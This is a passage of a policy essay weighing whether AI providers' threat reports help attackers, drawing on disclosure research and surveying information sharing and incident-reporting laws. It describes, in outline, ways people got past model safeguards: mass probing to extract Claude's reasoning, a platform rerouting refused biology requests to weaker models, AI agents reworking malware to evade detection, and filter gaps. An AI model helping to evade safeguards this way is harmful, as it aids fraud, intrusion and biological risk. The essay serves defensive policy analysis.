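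Descriptions of an attacker's behaviour stay useful longer than descriptions of its files. However often GTG-20006 rebuilt its files, it still had to get into people's email, keep its access and take the messages out. It did this by tricking people into approving a login, registering its own devices with the victim's organisation and exporting entire mailboxes. A security team can watch for an unfamiliar device followed by a huge export of email without knowing anything about the malware. It can also investigate a computer that has stopped updating for no clear reason. To avoid this detection, the attackers would have to change how they run the operation, which is harder than changing a file.

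Behaviour is harder to check automatically than files. A computer can compare a file with a list of fingerprints and make very few mistakes, but innocent behaviour can also trigger an alert, as when an employee buys a new phone or a lawyer exports a whole mailbox for a good reason. Somebody has to look into each alert, and a small organisation may not have anyone to do it.

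## Do public reports teach attackers?

A threat report can teach attackers how to cause harm, how to get past the provider's safeguards, and something about how the provider detects misuse. Each depends on different details, so a provider that removes the dangerous parts of a method may still reveal how it caught the user.

### What a report can give away

The risk of teaching attackers comes mostly from publishing exact wording, quantities, settings, tools and sequences. A report on the imaginary fraud ring would reveal its method if the provider printed the messages that worked best, the order in which the ring sent them and the software that kept hundreds of conversations going. Saying that the ring pretended to be in love with its victims would reveal almost nothing, because scammers already know that trick. An account of what the criminals tried without success can also help the next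 group, which can skip those attempts.

A way past the safeguards might be wording that worked after a refusal, an invented purpose that got the model to comply, or the name of a service that blocks less. In its September 2026 chapter on copying of its models, Anthropic describes several tricks that companies used to make Claude reveal its internal reasoning. One had worked, and Anthropic wrote that it was still adding new defences against that trick.

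A company reveals its detection methods when it explains what first made it suspicious, how it connected the accounts, or which mistakes exposed the users. Anthropic lists several careless mistakes by one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, who left servers and passwords exposed. The list helps other investigators understand the case, but a careful criminal could use it as a checklist of mistakes to avoid.

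A provider can limit the damage from some disclosures more easily than others. Before publishing, it can block a trick that gets past its safeguards, although other companies' models may still be vulnerable. It can replace a detection signal that attackers have learned to avoid, if it has others, but it can't make anyone forget a method it has described.

### Loose lips and open code

Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers in the Second World War learned that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Swire (2004) tried to work out when each slogan is right. He asked two questions about a disclosure, which were how much it tells attackers that they would not otherwise have found out, and how much it helps defenders fix a weakness or notice that they have one. Their answers give four cases, shown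 here with an example of each from AI misuse.

| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain: scammers pretend to be in love | Open source: a web domain that the ring uses |
| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military: the score at which a provider investigates an account | Information sharing: a trick that works on several companies' models |

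A single threat report can contain details from all four cases, so the provider has to decide whether each detail is safe to publish, rather than judging the report as a whole.

Swire also explained why secrecy works better for armies than for software. A hidden minefield may surprise an attacker who gets only one chance to cross it. But a hacker can test a firewall thousands of times with almost no effort and learn something from each attempt, so its defenses don't stay secret for long.

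An AI provider's safeguards against individual requests are more like the firewall. Anthropic describes one company that sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would extract the model's reasoning. Most failed, but the company learned which ones worked without needing a public report, and used them in a larger campaign.

Attackers have a harder time testing investigations that span many conversations than testing refusals, because a refusal immediately follows the request that caused it, while a user whose account is closed after three weeks can only guess at the reason. Suppose a scammer suspects that one of ten habits led to the ban. Changing one habit at a time, and waiting three weeks each time to see whether another ban follows, could take up to 30 weeks. The scammer could instead learn which habit it was from one sentence in a threat report.

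Swire's model allows for this difference. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the security blog Shostack + Friends, explains that one of the model's variables is how much attackers learn from each attack, and that Swire thought secrecy helps a great deal with surveillance. A provider's investigators do a kind of surveillance, so they have a better reason to hide their methods than a firewall maker does.

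### Harms that nobody can patch

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but delayed releasing the full version because it was worried about misuse. Critics replied with arguments from computer security that malicious people would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether those arguments, which work for software flaws, also work for AI research.

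Shevlane and Dafoe first consider whether attackers would get the knowledge without publication, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. They then consider whether attackers could understand and use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to come up with it.

They ask similar questions about defenders, and also whether an effective remedy exists, how many people will work on it, and how expensive it is to put in place. Software flaws are usually easier to remedy because the maker can write a fix in weeks and send it to every customer over the internet. They contrast this with a lock researcher's discovery, published in 2003, of how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete solution was to replace the master-key system, which meant changing physical locks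 all over the world.

Misuse of AI often exploits human habits, which are even harder to change than locks. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who imitated a chief executive on the telephone with artificial speech. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, and no update can remove that habit. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but somebody would have to monitor ordinary calls and deal with false alarms.

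Attackers can also use detection software to learn how to avoid it. The team that built Grover, a model that writes fake news, also built a detector. When they used it to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to recognise, unless the detector was then trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason not to give everyone the detector. The Russian group GTG-20006 did something similar when its agents rebuilt malware until security products stopped detecting it.

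They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They consider only the effects on security, so a paper could make security worse and still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

Their argument was about research papers, but a threat report describes a method that at least one attacker already has, because the company found someone using it. That weakens the case for secrecy if criminals share what they know, as scammers do, but not if the only person who knows the method works alone in a laboratory.

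The Goldilocks zone has probably also grown since 2020. A reader who can't turn an outline into a working program may now be able to ask an AI model to do it. Removing the code from a report but leaving a clear description therefore gives a company less protection than it would have six years ago.

### A scam technique and a biological one

The theory can be written as an inequality. Publishing a detail reduces harm if

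*D* × *p* × *s* > *A* × *q* × *h*

where *D* is the number of defenders it reaches, *p* is the share of them who learn something new and can act on it, and *s* is the harm each of those prevents. On the other side, *A* is the number of attackers, *q* is the share who learn something new and can use it, and *h* is the extra harm each of those causes.

Here are invented numbers for a common scam technique and a rare biological one, with all harm expressed in money for simplicity.

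| | Scam technique | Biological technique |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders reached (*D*) | 2,000 companies | 200 laboratories and agencies |
| Share who learn and can act (*p*) | 5% | 5% |
| Harm each prevents (*s*) | $200,000 | $1 million |
| **Expected harm prevented** | **$20 million** | **$10 million** |
| Potential attackers (*A*) | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share who learn and can use it (*q*) | 1% | One in a million |
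| Extra harm each causes (*h*) | $50,000 | $1 trillion |
| **Expected harm added** | **$5 million** | **$100 million** |

With these numbers, the company should publish the scam technique and withhold the biological one. The biological detail would almost certainly never help anyone cause harm, but if each of 100 people has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to cause a trillion-dollar loss, the expected loss is $100 million, which is more than the benefit of publishing it.

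The company can improve on both decisions. If it publishes the scam technique without the scammers' exact messages, the share of attackers who gain anything might fall from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, which would reduce the added harm to $1 million. The banks and dating sites would lose very little. For the biological technique, only ten organisations in the example can act, so the company could contact them privately and get nearly all of the $10 million benefit with much less risk. It would struggle to warn companies about the scam privately, because it doesn't know which 100 of the 2,000 will act.

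The answer for the biological case is much less certain than it looks. If the chance for each attacker is one in a hundred million, the expected harm falls to $1 million, which is less than the benefit of publishing. Nobody can reliably tell that probability from the one assumed earlier. A company can check its guess about the scam by asking banks whether their losses changed, and it can write the next report differently. It may not get a second chance with a pandemic, so caution makes sense even if the best estimate slightly favours publication.

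Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what rule they would like everyone in the field to follow, since otherwise each person can use everybody else as an excuse. They therefore reject the argument that a company can reduce its estimate of *q* because a competitor will probably publish the same thing soon. Asking the same question would also help in cases where five companies might each publish a harmless part of a method that becomes dangerous when someone puts the parts together.

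### What happened when people published software flaws

The nearest measurements come from computer security, where researchers can count attacks on a particular flaw before and after someone publishes it.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, recorded traffic to 14 honeypots during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Honeypots are decoy computers with no real users, so any traffic that reaches them is suspicious. The researchers chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted how often someone tried to exploit each one. During each period, a flaw was secret, published without a patch (an update that fixes it), or patched.

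They estimated the effects in several ways. The figures below are changes in the number of attacks per computer per day.

| Method | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing average changes between periods | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| Regression that allows for differences between flaws | +0.11 | +0.17 |

The results of both methods suggest that publication increases attacks, but they differ on how much, and even on whether a patch reduces them. In a further model that accounted for the time since each event, a patch reduced attacks by an average of about 31 a day. That is hard to reconcile with the raw data, in which even secret flaws attracted an average of only 0.55 attacks.

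Some of the confusion comes from the sample, in which only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. The entire 0.74 increase also comes from the first three comparisons between periods, which ended in January 2003. In the other five, publication made almost no difference on average. The study is decent evidence that publication can increase attacks, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much.

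Arora and colleagues found that when a flaw became public without a patch, the first attack came an average of 40 days later, compared with 16 days when a patch was released at the same time. They think attackers learned from the patches, which show what the software maker had to change. Similarly, an AI provider that announces how it blocked a trick could help people try it on a competitor's model.

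The later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), followed real companies instead of decoys. It compared full disclosure, where everyone is told about a flaw at once, with limited disclosure, where the software's maker or security companies are told first. It used 2.4 billion alerts from systems that watch for intruders at 960 firms. According to Bhattacharya's seminar notes on the study, the alerts came from 2006 and 2007, and the study modeled separately how fast attacks spread, how soon a firm was first attacked and how many attacks there were.

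Attacks spread faster under full disclosure, reached more of the firms and were more likely to hit a firm for the first time on any given day. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because they also ended sooner. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier paper on the same number of firms, found a slight decrease in the total. The authors' summaries give the direction of these effects, but not how much faster or wider the attacks spread.

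Ransbotham and Mitra warned on LSE's business blog against concluding that limited disclosure is better. Attackers give up when a method stops working, so the earlier end to the attacks suggests that firms protected themselves sooner. The burden may also fall unevenly, since a well-staffed bank can respond within days while a small charity may not. The effect of full disclosure was larger when people were reporting many other flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked security staff. People who discover flaws choose how to disclose them, and the flaws they announce publicly may differ from those they report privately.

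The kind of detail in a report seems to matter a great deal. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* studied flaws published between 2017 and 2020. When someone released exploit code, a working program that takes advantage of a flaw, before a patch was available, attacks began an average of 98 days earlier than for other flaws. Organisations also fixed these flaws about ten days more slowly, although supporters of early release say it pushes them to act faster. The code probably didn't cause the whole 98-day difference, because attackers and researchers may both be drawn to the most useful flaws. Still, the finding is a good reason to keep working code and exact prompts out of a threat report.

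Misuse reports differ from vulnerability notices, though. A vulnerability notice describes one flaw in one product, and everyone who uses the product can install the same fix. The report on the fraud ring describes human behavior, and no software update can stop lonely people from answering a scammer's messages. Researchers can also use software to count attempts to exploit a known flaw, but nobody can count how many scammers have adopted a new way of asking for money. Both main studies also used data from before 2008, when attackers had no AI models to help them turn a description of a flaw into a program that exploits it.

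Stewart and Cross (2013) studied something closer to a misuse report: a public announcement that criminals are already exploiting a flaw. Such announcements help defenders decide what to fix first, but other attackers also learn from them that the flaw can be exploited in practice. Stewart and Cross reviewed cases over many years and found some in which the information helped the public defend itself and some in which it encouraged more attacks.

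### Did the November 2025 report spread the method?

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese campaign in which AI agents did most of the work. In September 2026 it wrote that this operating model had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", including state services, criminals and a single French-speaking activist who broke into the systems of at least 14 organisations. The spread raises the question of whether the November report contained enough detail to help attackers, although critics had complained that it contained too little to be useful to defenders.

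The order of events is consistent with that. The report received worldwide attention, and its most valuable information may have been that the approach worked. An attacker unsure whether to spend a month building such a system could read that somebody had already used one. Removing technical details from the report would not have hidden that.

But the attackers had other ways to learn. Anthropic says that anyone can download public attack frameworks that do much the same job, and that several of the operations used these frameworks or modified versions of them. Other groups built their own tools, but those that downloaded a finished one didn't need to reconstruct it from a news story.

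The method also resembles how ordinary programmers work, giving a coding agent some tools and letting it divide the job among other agents and save its notes for the next session. According to Guru and colleagues, the November attackers connected Claude Code to freely available security-testing software, which is a fairly obvious thing to try for a hacker who already uses both. The models were also improving quickly, so an attacker who had failed with this approach in the summer of 2025 might have succeeded with the same instructions the following spring.

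Part of the apparent spread may come from Anthropic's own searches, because investigators who look for a pattern will find more of it. Guru and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the company was developing ways to detect attacks in which AI carries out many steps by itself.

The share of riskier accounts rose among the 832 that Anthropic studied, but that doesn't show whether the report taught attackers, because the second half of the study began around September 2025, about two months before the report appeared. Monthly figures would be more informative. If the share was already climbing steadily in September and October, publication probably mattered little. A jump in December would give more reason to suspect that the report helped attackers.

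Publication was probably a minor cause of the method's spread. The public frameworks and better models would have been enough to spread it, and the operations Anthropic describes as unconnected could all have used them. The report may have given some attackers the idea a few weeks or months earlier, as full disclosure did with software flaws, but there is no direct evidence even for that.

### Do attackers read this material?

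Attackers certainly read other security publications. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate appeared to collect bug-bounty submissions (reports of flaws that companies pay people to find) and use them to study particular targets. Other criminals try to exploit newly announced flaws before organisations install the patch. The Chinese group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 had its agents look up published demonstrations of earlier attacks while they searched for new flaws.

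States also follow public disclosures closely. A Chinese intelligence writer asked Claude about an American microwave weapon only days after it became public, partly to develop countermeasures. Someone in a similar job probably reads AI companies' reports on Chinese operations.

Even so, Anthropic's September case studies on hacking, biology and fraud don't describe anyone who learned a technique from an AI company's threat report. They do describe people who learned from being blocked. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology requests to models with weaker safeguards, and wrote a test that failed if a request Claude would normally refuse still reached Claude. This happened months before Anthropic published the case.

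Even an unpublicised ban teaches the banned users something about the provider's defences. Publishing a report lets other attackers learn it too, without losing an account.

AI companies are unusually well placed to find out how often attackers copy methods from public reports. People who want to do this may well paste a report into a chatbot and ask for help, or mention the group that used the method. Anthropic could search the conversations of accounts it bans for hacking and publish the number that referred to its own reports or a competitor's. This would be better than guessing, though it would miss anyone who read a report without mentioning it.

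### Hacking in detail, biology in outline

Anthropic's September report treats different kinds of harm very differently.

| Kind of detail | Hacking cases | Biological cases |
|---|---|---|
| People | Online aliases; for some, a likely city and a past employer | Working scientists, unnamed |
| Methods | Stage-by-stage workflows and a list of skills the attackers wrote for their agents | The general aim of the research |
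| Technical traces | Internet addresses, domains and names of malware | None |
| Safeguards | What Claude helped with | What the biological classifier is meant to block, and that some worrying work gets past it by design |

Weighing the benefit to defenders against the help to attackers justifies most of the difference in how much detail is published about hacking and about dangerous viruses. Thousands of security teams can use an attacker's internet address, and the attacker gains little from seeing it published. Anthropic also says that the hacking techniques were already familiar. Very few organisations could use the details of an experiment on a dangerous virus, and a malicious reader could do enormous harm with them.

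Anthropic says it wants to protect the scientists, which explains why the report leaves out names and countries. It doesn't explain why the report also omits the research techniques, and the obvious reason is that describing them could teach an attacker. Anthropic also says it is withholding the specific biological agents, but it names a virus or a group of viruses in three of the five cases, so it may mean the exact strains. Naming a well-known virus probably teaches an attacker nothing, and it lets health officials understand what kind of work worried the company.

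The information about the classifier is a harder case. Anthropic uses it to argue that automated filters can't distinguish good from bad intentions in advanced biology, and that only verified users should have access to the strongest capabilities. Governments need to know about this limit. But a malicious researcher can learn from the same passage what sort of project is less likely to trigger the filters. Anthropic could probably have made the argument publicly while describing less of the work that got through, and shared the remaining details with governments and other AI companies.

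Anthropic divided the information more carefully in the dating-app case. It publicly explained in outline that the developers hid parts of the apps from Apple's and Google's app reviewers, and it sent the two companies the specifics privately. The outline is enough for bank staff or dating-app users to understand the deception, and only Apple and Google can change how they review apps.

Anthropic is less consistent within the hacking chapter. It doesn't name the major security product in which members of GTG-10007 discovered several unknown flaws. But in the case of the French-speaking activist, it names widely used website software and the general type of a previously undocumented flaw that had worked on at least four sites, without mentioning a fix. That passage is a vulnerability notice, so the evidence from software flaws applies to it directly. A skilled reader now knows where to look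 for the flaw, and owners of affected websites can't tell from the report whether a fix exists. If the software's maker had already fixed the flaw, Anthropic should have told readers to install the update. If not, it should have left out the software's name.

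## Who can be told in confidence, and what must be reported by law?

Anthropic could have told the maker of the website software about the flaw without telling anyone else. Companies that want to do more than quietly ban an account, but less than publish a report, can share information in confidence in several ways, and some laws now require them to pass information on. The fraud ring helps show what each of these options and laws covers. Suppose an American provider discovers that the ring used its chatbot for three months, through five accounts, to take $3 million from 60 people in ten countries, several of them in the European Union. The provider bans all five accounts and knows of no deaths.

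### The exchange among AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded non-profit with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about their models. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members can share. The first is weaknesses in models, including *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and may include technical indicators and information about likely threat actors. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with biological weapons.

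A company may use the information it receives only for certain safety and security purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine such purposes, including threat detection, model testing and safety research. This limit presumably stops a company from using a competitor's weaknesses in a sales pitch.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says the forum also used the exchange to write guidance on biology and computer security requests that could serve good or bad purposes. Three months later the forum said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It didn't say how many warnings had been shared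 or give an example of an attack that one had stopped, so outsiders can't tell how much the exchange is used. Its best-known use is to protect the companies' own property. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together through the forum to counter the copying of their models by Chinese competitors.

The agreement probably doesn't cover the fraud ring, because its members never attacked the model and writing love letters isn't a dangerous capability. The forum says it keeps the scope narrow because open-ended sharing overwhelms people with low-value reports. That makes sense for an exchange among specialists in jailbreaks and biological risk, but it leaves companies to share information about fraud informally. The provider could write to another AI company directly, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about the returning users in Kenya.

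The dating site, the banks, xAI and the Chinese developers aren't members of the forum. It has planned a trial with non-member AI companies, and in May 2026 it was still exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

### Security firms, governments and researchers

Companies in other sectors, such as banking and electricity, have for decades sent each other warnings through information sharing and analysis centres. In June 2026 the forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that these centres are complemented by the AI companies' own channels, which are the forum's exchange and the voluntary links that many developers already have to the American government. Some of those links run through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he advised policymakers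 to make sure that existing channels can handle information about the most advanced models, rather than create entirely new ones. For the fraud ring, the banks' centre would probably be more useful than the forum's exchange or the government links, because its members can stop payments.

People who share warnings commonly label them under the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention for how far recipients may pass them on. Recipients may not share a red warning with anyone else. They may pass an amber one to colleagues and clients who need it, a green one to the wider professional community, and a clear one to anybody. The provider might mark the names of the ring's victims red and the ring's web domains green. The labels have no legal force of their own, so people follow them mainly because anyone who ignores them may not get the next warning.

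Governments have powers that companies lack, such as ordering a bank to identify an account holder. But a company that volunteers information to a government may lose control over it. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on when the public can obtain material that companies voluntarily give to agencies. A provider that expects its warning to become public may shorten it or deliver it by phone instead.

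Researchers have much less access. No AI company is known to share its records of misuse through anything like Twitter's research consortium. European law lets researchers get some data about very large platforms, but private chatbot conversations are harder to get that way.

### Incident databases

An incident database collects reports of harm involving AI so that people can study many cases together. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group since 2020, accepts reports from anyone. Most submissions point to news stories, and editors check them and group reports of the same event under one number. The OECD's monitor, which covered X's claims about Chinese accounts, gathers news articles automatically. MITRE keeps the catalogue of attackers' methods that Anthropic used in its study of banned accounts. Since 2024 it has also run a more private scheme, in which organisations submit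 reports of attacks on AI systems and receive anonymised data in return.

The public databases include only what somebody has already made public. If the provider bans the fraud ring quietly, no entry appears. One of the 60 victims might tell a newspaper about the scam, but probably doesn't know that a chatbot wrote the messages, let alone which one. The databases are useful for finding examples, but a rise in entries doesn't necessarily mean that misuse has increased, because companies may have become more open or journalists more interested.

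### What holds sharing back

Privacy is a serious obstacle to sharing conversations and a smaller one to sharing indicators. The GDPR recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest that can justify using personal data, but only as far as strictly necessary. Sending the dating site a list of false profiles would be easier to justify than sending it three months of messages from lonely people.

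Companies also worry that if they report a trick that defeats their safeguards, competitors will learn about the weakness. The forum warns that sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage.

Competition law adds to the worry because it restricts what rival companies may agree among themselves. A provider takes little risk by telling another about a web domain. But if the six members agreed never to serve a certain reseller, the reseller might call it a boycott. If they agreed to delay their next models until they had fixed a flaw, a regulator might call it a restriction of output. Company lawyers have to decide where each exchange falls between these cases, and they may find it safest to advise against the exchange.

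People disagree about how much antitrust law restricts cooperation between AI companies. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked US competition regulators to create explicit safe harbours after the agencies sought comments in February 2026 on how businesses may collaborate. By contrast, the lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several lawful ways to cooperate and more room to do so than the debate suggests.

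The forum's experience fits Miller's view fairly well, because six of the largest competitors have shared information since 2025 without a special exemption. But they first spent about a year working with their lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. A small AI company may not be able to afford that much legal work, so clearer rules would help it more than they would help Google.

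### A liability shield due to expire on 11 December

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the federal government or with one another. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, the Act also preserves attorney-client privilege in what they share. People usually call the law "CISA 2015", which is easy to confuse with the government agency that has the same initials.

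The law's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Since then, Congress has repeatedly renewed it for short periods and let it lapse. In February 2026 it renewed the protections retroactively, and they now expire on 11 December 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported on 2 November that the House of Representatives had included a ten-year renewal in its version of the annual defence bill and the Senate had not. The day before, 35 business groups had urged the negotiators to include it, arguing that AI now shortens the time between finding a weakness and exploiting it.

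Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, is the main obstacle to a long renewal. He wants any such renewal to come with a ban on government pressure on social media companies to restrict speech, which brings the quarrel over Twitter and the censorship allegations into a debate about sharing technical warnings. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes bills with support from both parties that would extend the protections to 2035, none of which has got past this dispute.

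The lapses seem to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Companies that already share have contracts, colleagues and habits that survive a lapse, but it is harder to detect sharing that never began.

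Even if Congress renews the law, it may not help with the fraud ring. The law covers threats to the security of computers and the information on them, and it excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. The definition would include a web page that steals passwords but probably not a message that falsely declares love, although the same people may use both. Anyone who shares information under the law must also remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat, which would exclude most of what the victims wrote.

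Daniel thinks the definitions could already cover much of what AI companies need to share, but that Congress should add newer problems such as distillation. A separate bill, introduced in July 2026 by the Democratic senator Adam Schiff and a Republican colleague, would give AI developers an *affirmative defence* against antitrust claims. A competitor or regulator could still sue, but the company would win if it proved that it had acted in good faith and only to address a listed security risk. The Office of Senator Schiff's summary of the bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), gives the theft, distillation and weaponisation of American models as examples of such risks. The fraud ring's activity resembles none of these, so the bill addresses Anthropic's complaints about Alibaba and Moonshot better than it addresses the problems of the ring's victims.

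### What the law requires

The exchanges so far are all voluntary. Mandatory reporting laws mostly concern online content or disasters, and fraud committed with a chatbot doesn't fit neatly into either category. The separate American rules on child-abuse material don't apply to such fraud.

| Law | What triggers it | Deadline | Who is told | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act: reasons | A hosting service removes content or closes an account because of illegal or forbidden content | When the restriction begins | The user; online platforms also tell the European Commission | Platforms' entries, without personal data |
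| EU Digital Services Act: danger to people | A hosting service suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Promptly | Police or courts in the country concerned | No |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
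| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | A yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A similar kind of incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report from the office |

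### The Digital Services Act and chatbots

The European Union wrote the Digital Services Act for companies that carry other people's content. The Act gives some types of service more duties than others. A *hosting service* stores information that users provide. An *online platform*, such as a social network, also spreads that information to the public at its users' request. Very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have further duties once the European Commission designates them.

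A chatbot doesn't fit these types neatly. It stores users' prompts and uploaded files, which looks like hosting, but the company's own model writes the answers. Private conversations don't make a chatbot an online platform, because they don't go to the public, but a page where users publish their own customised chatbots might make it one. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold for a very large search engine. But designating ChatGPT as a search engine wouldn't settle whether private chats count as hosting. Grok's posts on X are a simpler case, because the Commission already supervises X as a very large platform.

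If the provider's chatbot counts as hosting, Article 17 requires the provider to tell banned users, including fraudsters, the reasons for the decision, the facts behind it and how to challenge it. This information is valuable to a novelist whose murder scene set off a classifier, but it could also help a fraud ring work out how it was caught. The provider only has to be as specific as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, so it can presumably cite fraud without describing how it linked the five accounts.

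Online platforms must also send their reasons to a public database, which has received billions of entries since 2023. The chatbot provider would probably send nothing, since the ring's chats were private. The dating site that deletes the false profiles would normally have to submit an entry for each, unless it is a small business. The public could then count the removals but could not tell from the entries that one ring was behind them or that an AI wrote its messages.

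A less noticed duty may give the public more information. Services covered by the Act, except small ones, must publish yearly counts of their moderation decisions by type of violation and method of detection. Anthropic's figure of 11.4 million banned accounts has no such breakdown. If regulators or courts decide that the duty covers chatbots, Europeans would at least learn how many restrictions were for fraud.

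Article 18 requires a hosting service to tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information that gives rise to a *suspicion* that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. It would not apply to a scam that takes only money, but it would matter a great deal in a European case like Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's own test, an imminent and credible risk, seems more demanding. If a chatbot counts as hosting, a company that followed a test like OpenAI's could therefore still break European law.

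The Act also gives vetted researchers a right of access that Twitter's consortium never had. Since October 2025 they have been able to apply through national regulators for internal data from designated platforms and search engines. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and study systemic risks in the EU. A change of owner can't end this access the way it ended Twitter's, because the platform doesn't decide who qualifies. But the right covers only designated services, and a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. A provider would probably raise both objections to a request for its fraud investigations.

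### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and models directly. Since August 2025, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" (roughly, the most powerful models) have had to track, document and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this duty in August 2026.

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to harms including death or serious damage to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, but a general chatbot isn't normally one of them.

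The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A company has two days to report serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious breach of its own cybersecurity, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, send a final report within 60 days after that, and keep the documentation for at least five years. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code. Meta refused, but the duty in the Act still applies to it.

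Of all the laws, this one comes closest to covering the fraud ring, because $3 million is a large loss of property and the chatbot indirectly contributed to it. A provider could reasonably argue that the law requires a report. It could also argue that no report is required, because the AI system translated and wrote letters as intended and people used the letters to steal. I wouldn't rely much on either reading until the Commission or a court has chosen one.

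The ten-day deadline could apply if the misuse indirectly caused a victim's death. This is plausible, since the FBI has referred some victims of investment scams to suicide specialists. But the provider would first have to learn of the death, and it usually has no contact with the victims.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its list of critical safety incidents covers harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases where a model escapes control, deceives its developer or has its weights stolen. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

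The law's list of catastrophic risks includes fraud by a model that would be "theft by false pretense" if a person did it. But the model has to act without meaningful human oversight, and the losses have to reach the billion-dollar threshold. The ring's fraud would not qualify, because its members supervised every conversation and took $3 million, less than 1/300 of the threshold. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, with fewer than 50 dead and injured, would also fall outside this definition.

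New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Like California's law, it wouldn't require a report of a large but ordinary fraud.

These thresholds are high on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones, and Amazon's million unusable reports about child-abuse images are good evidence for that. But the forum represents companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in narrow rules. It also recommends that joining a voluntary exchange should never trigger a duty to report, because companies would otherwise share less. That is plausible, but six companies could then all know of a danger without any regulator knowing.

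### Proposals in Washington and Ottawa

Congress has not imposed a general duty on AI companies to report misuse. Schiff's bill would allow sharing but not require it. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), is meant to improve how the government tracks and processes AI security and safety incidents. Better tracking could make the incident databases more useful, but tracking still depends on someone sending reports.

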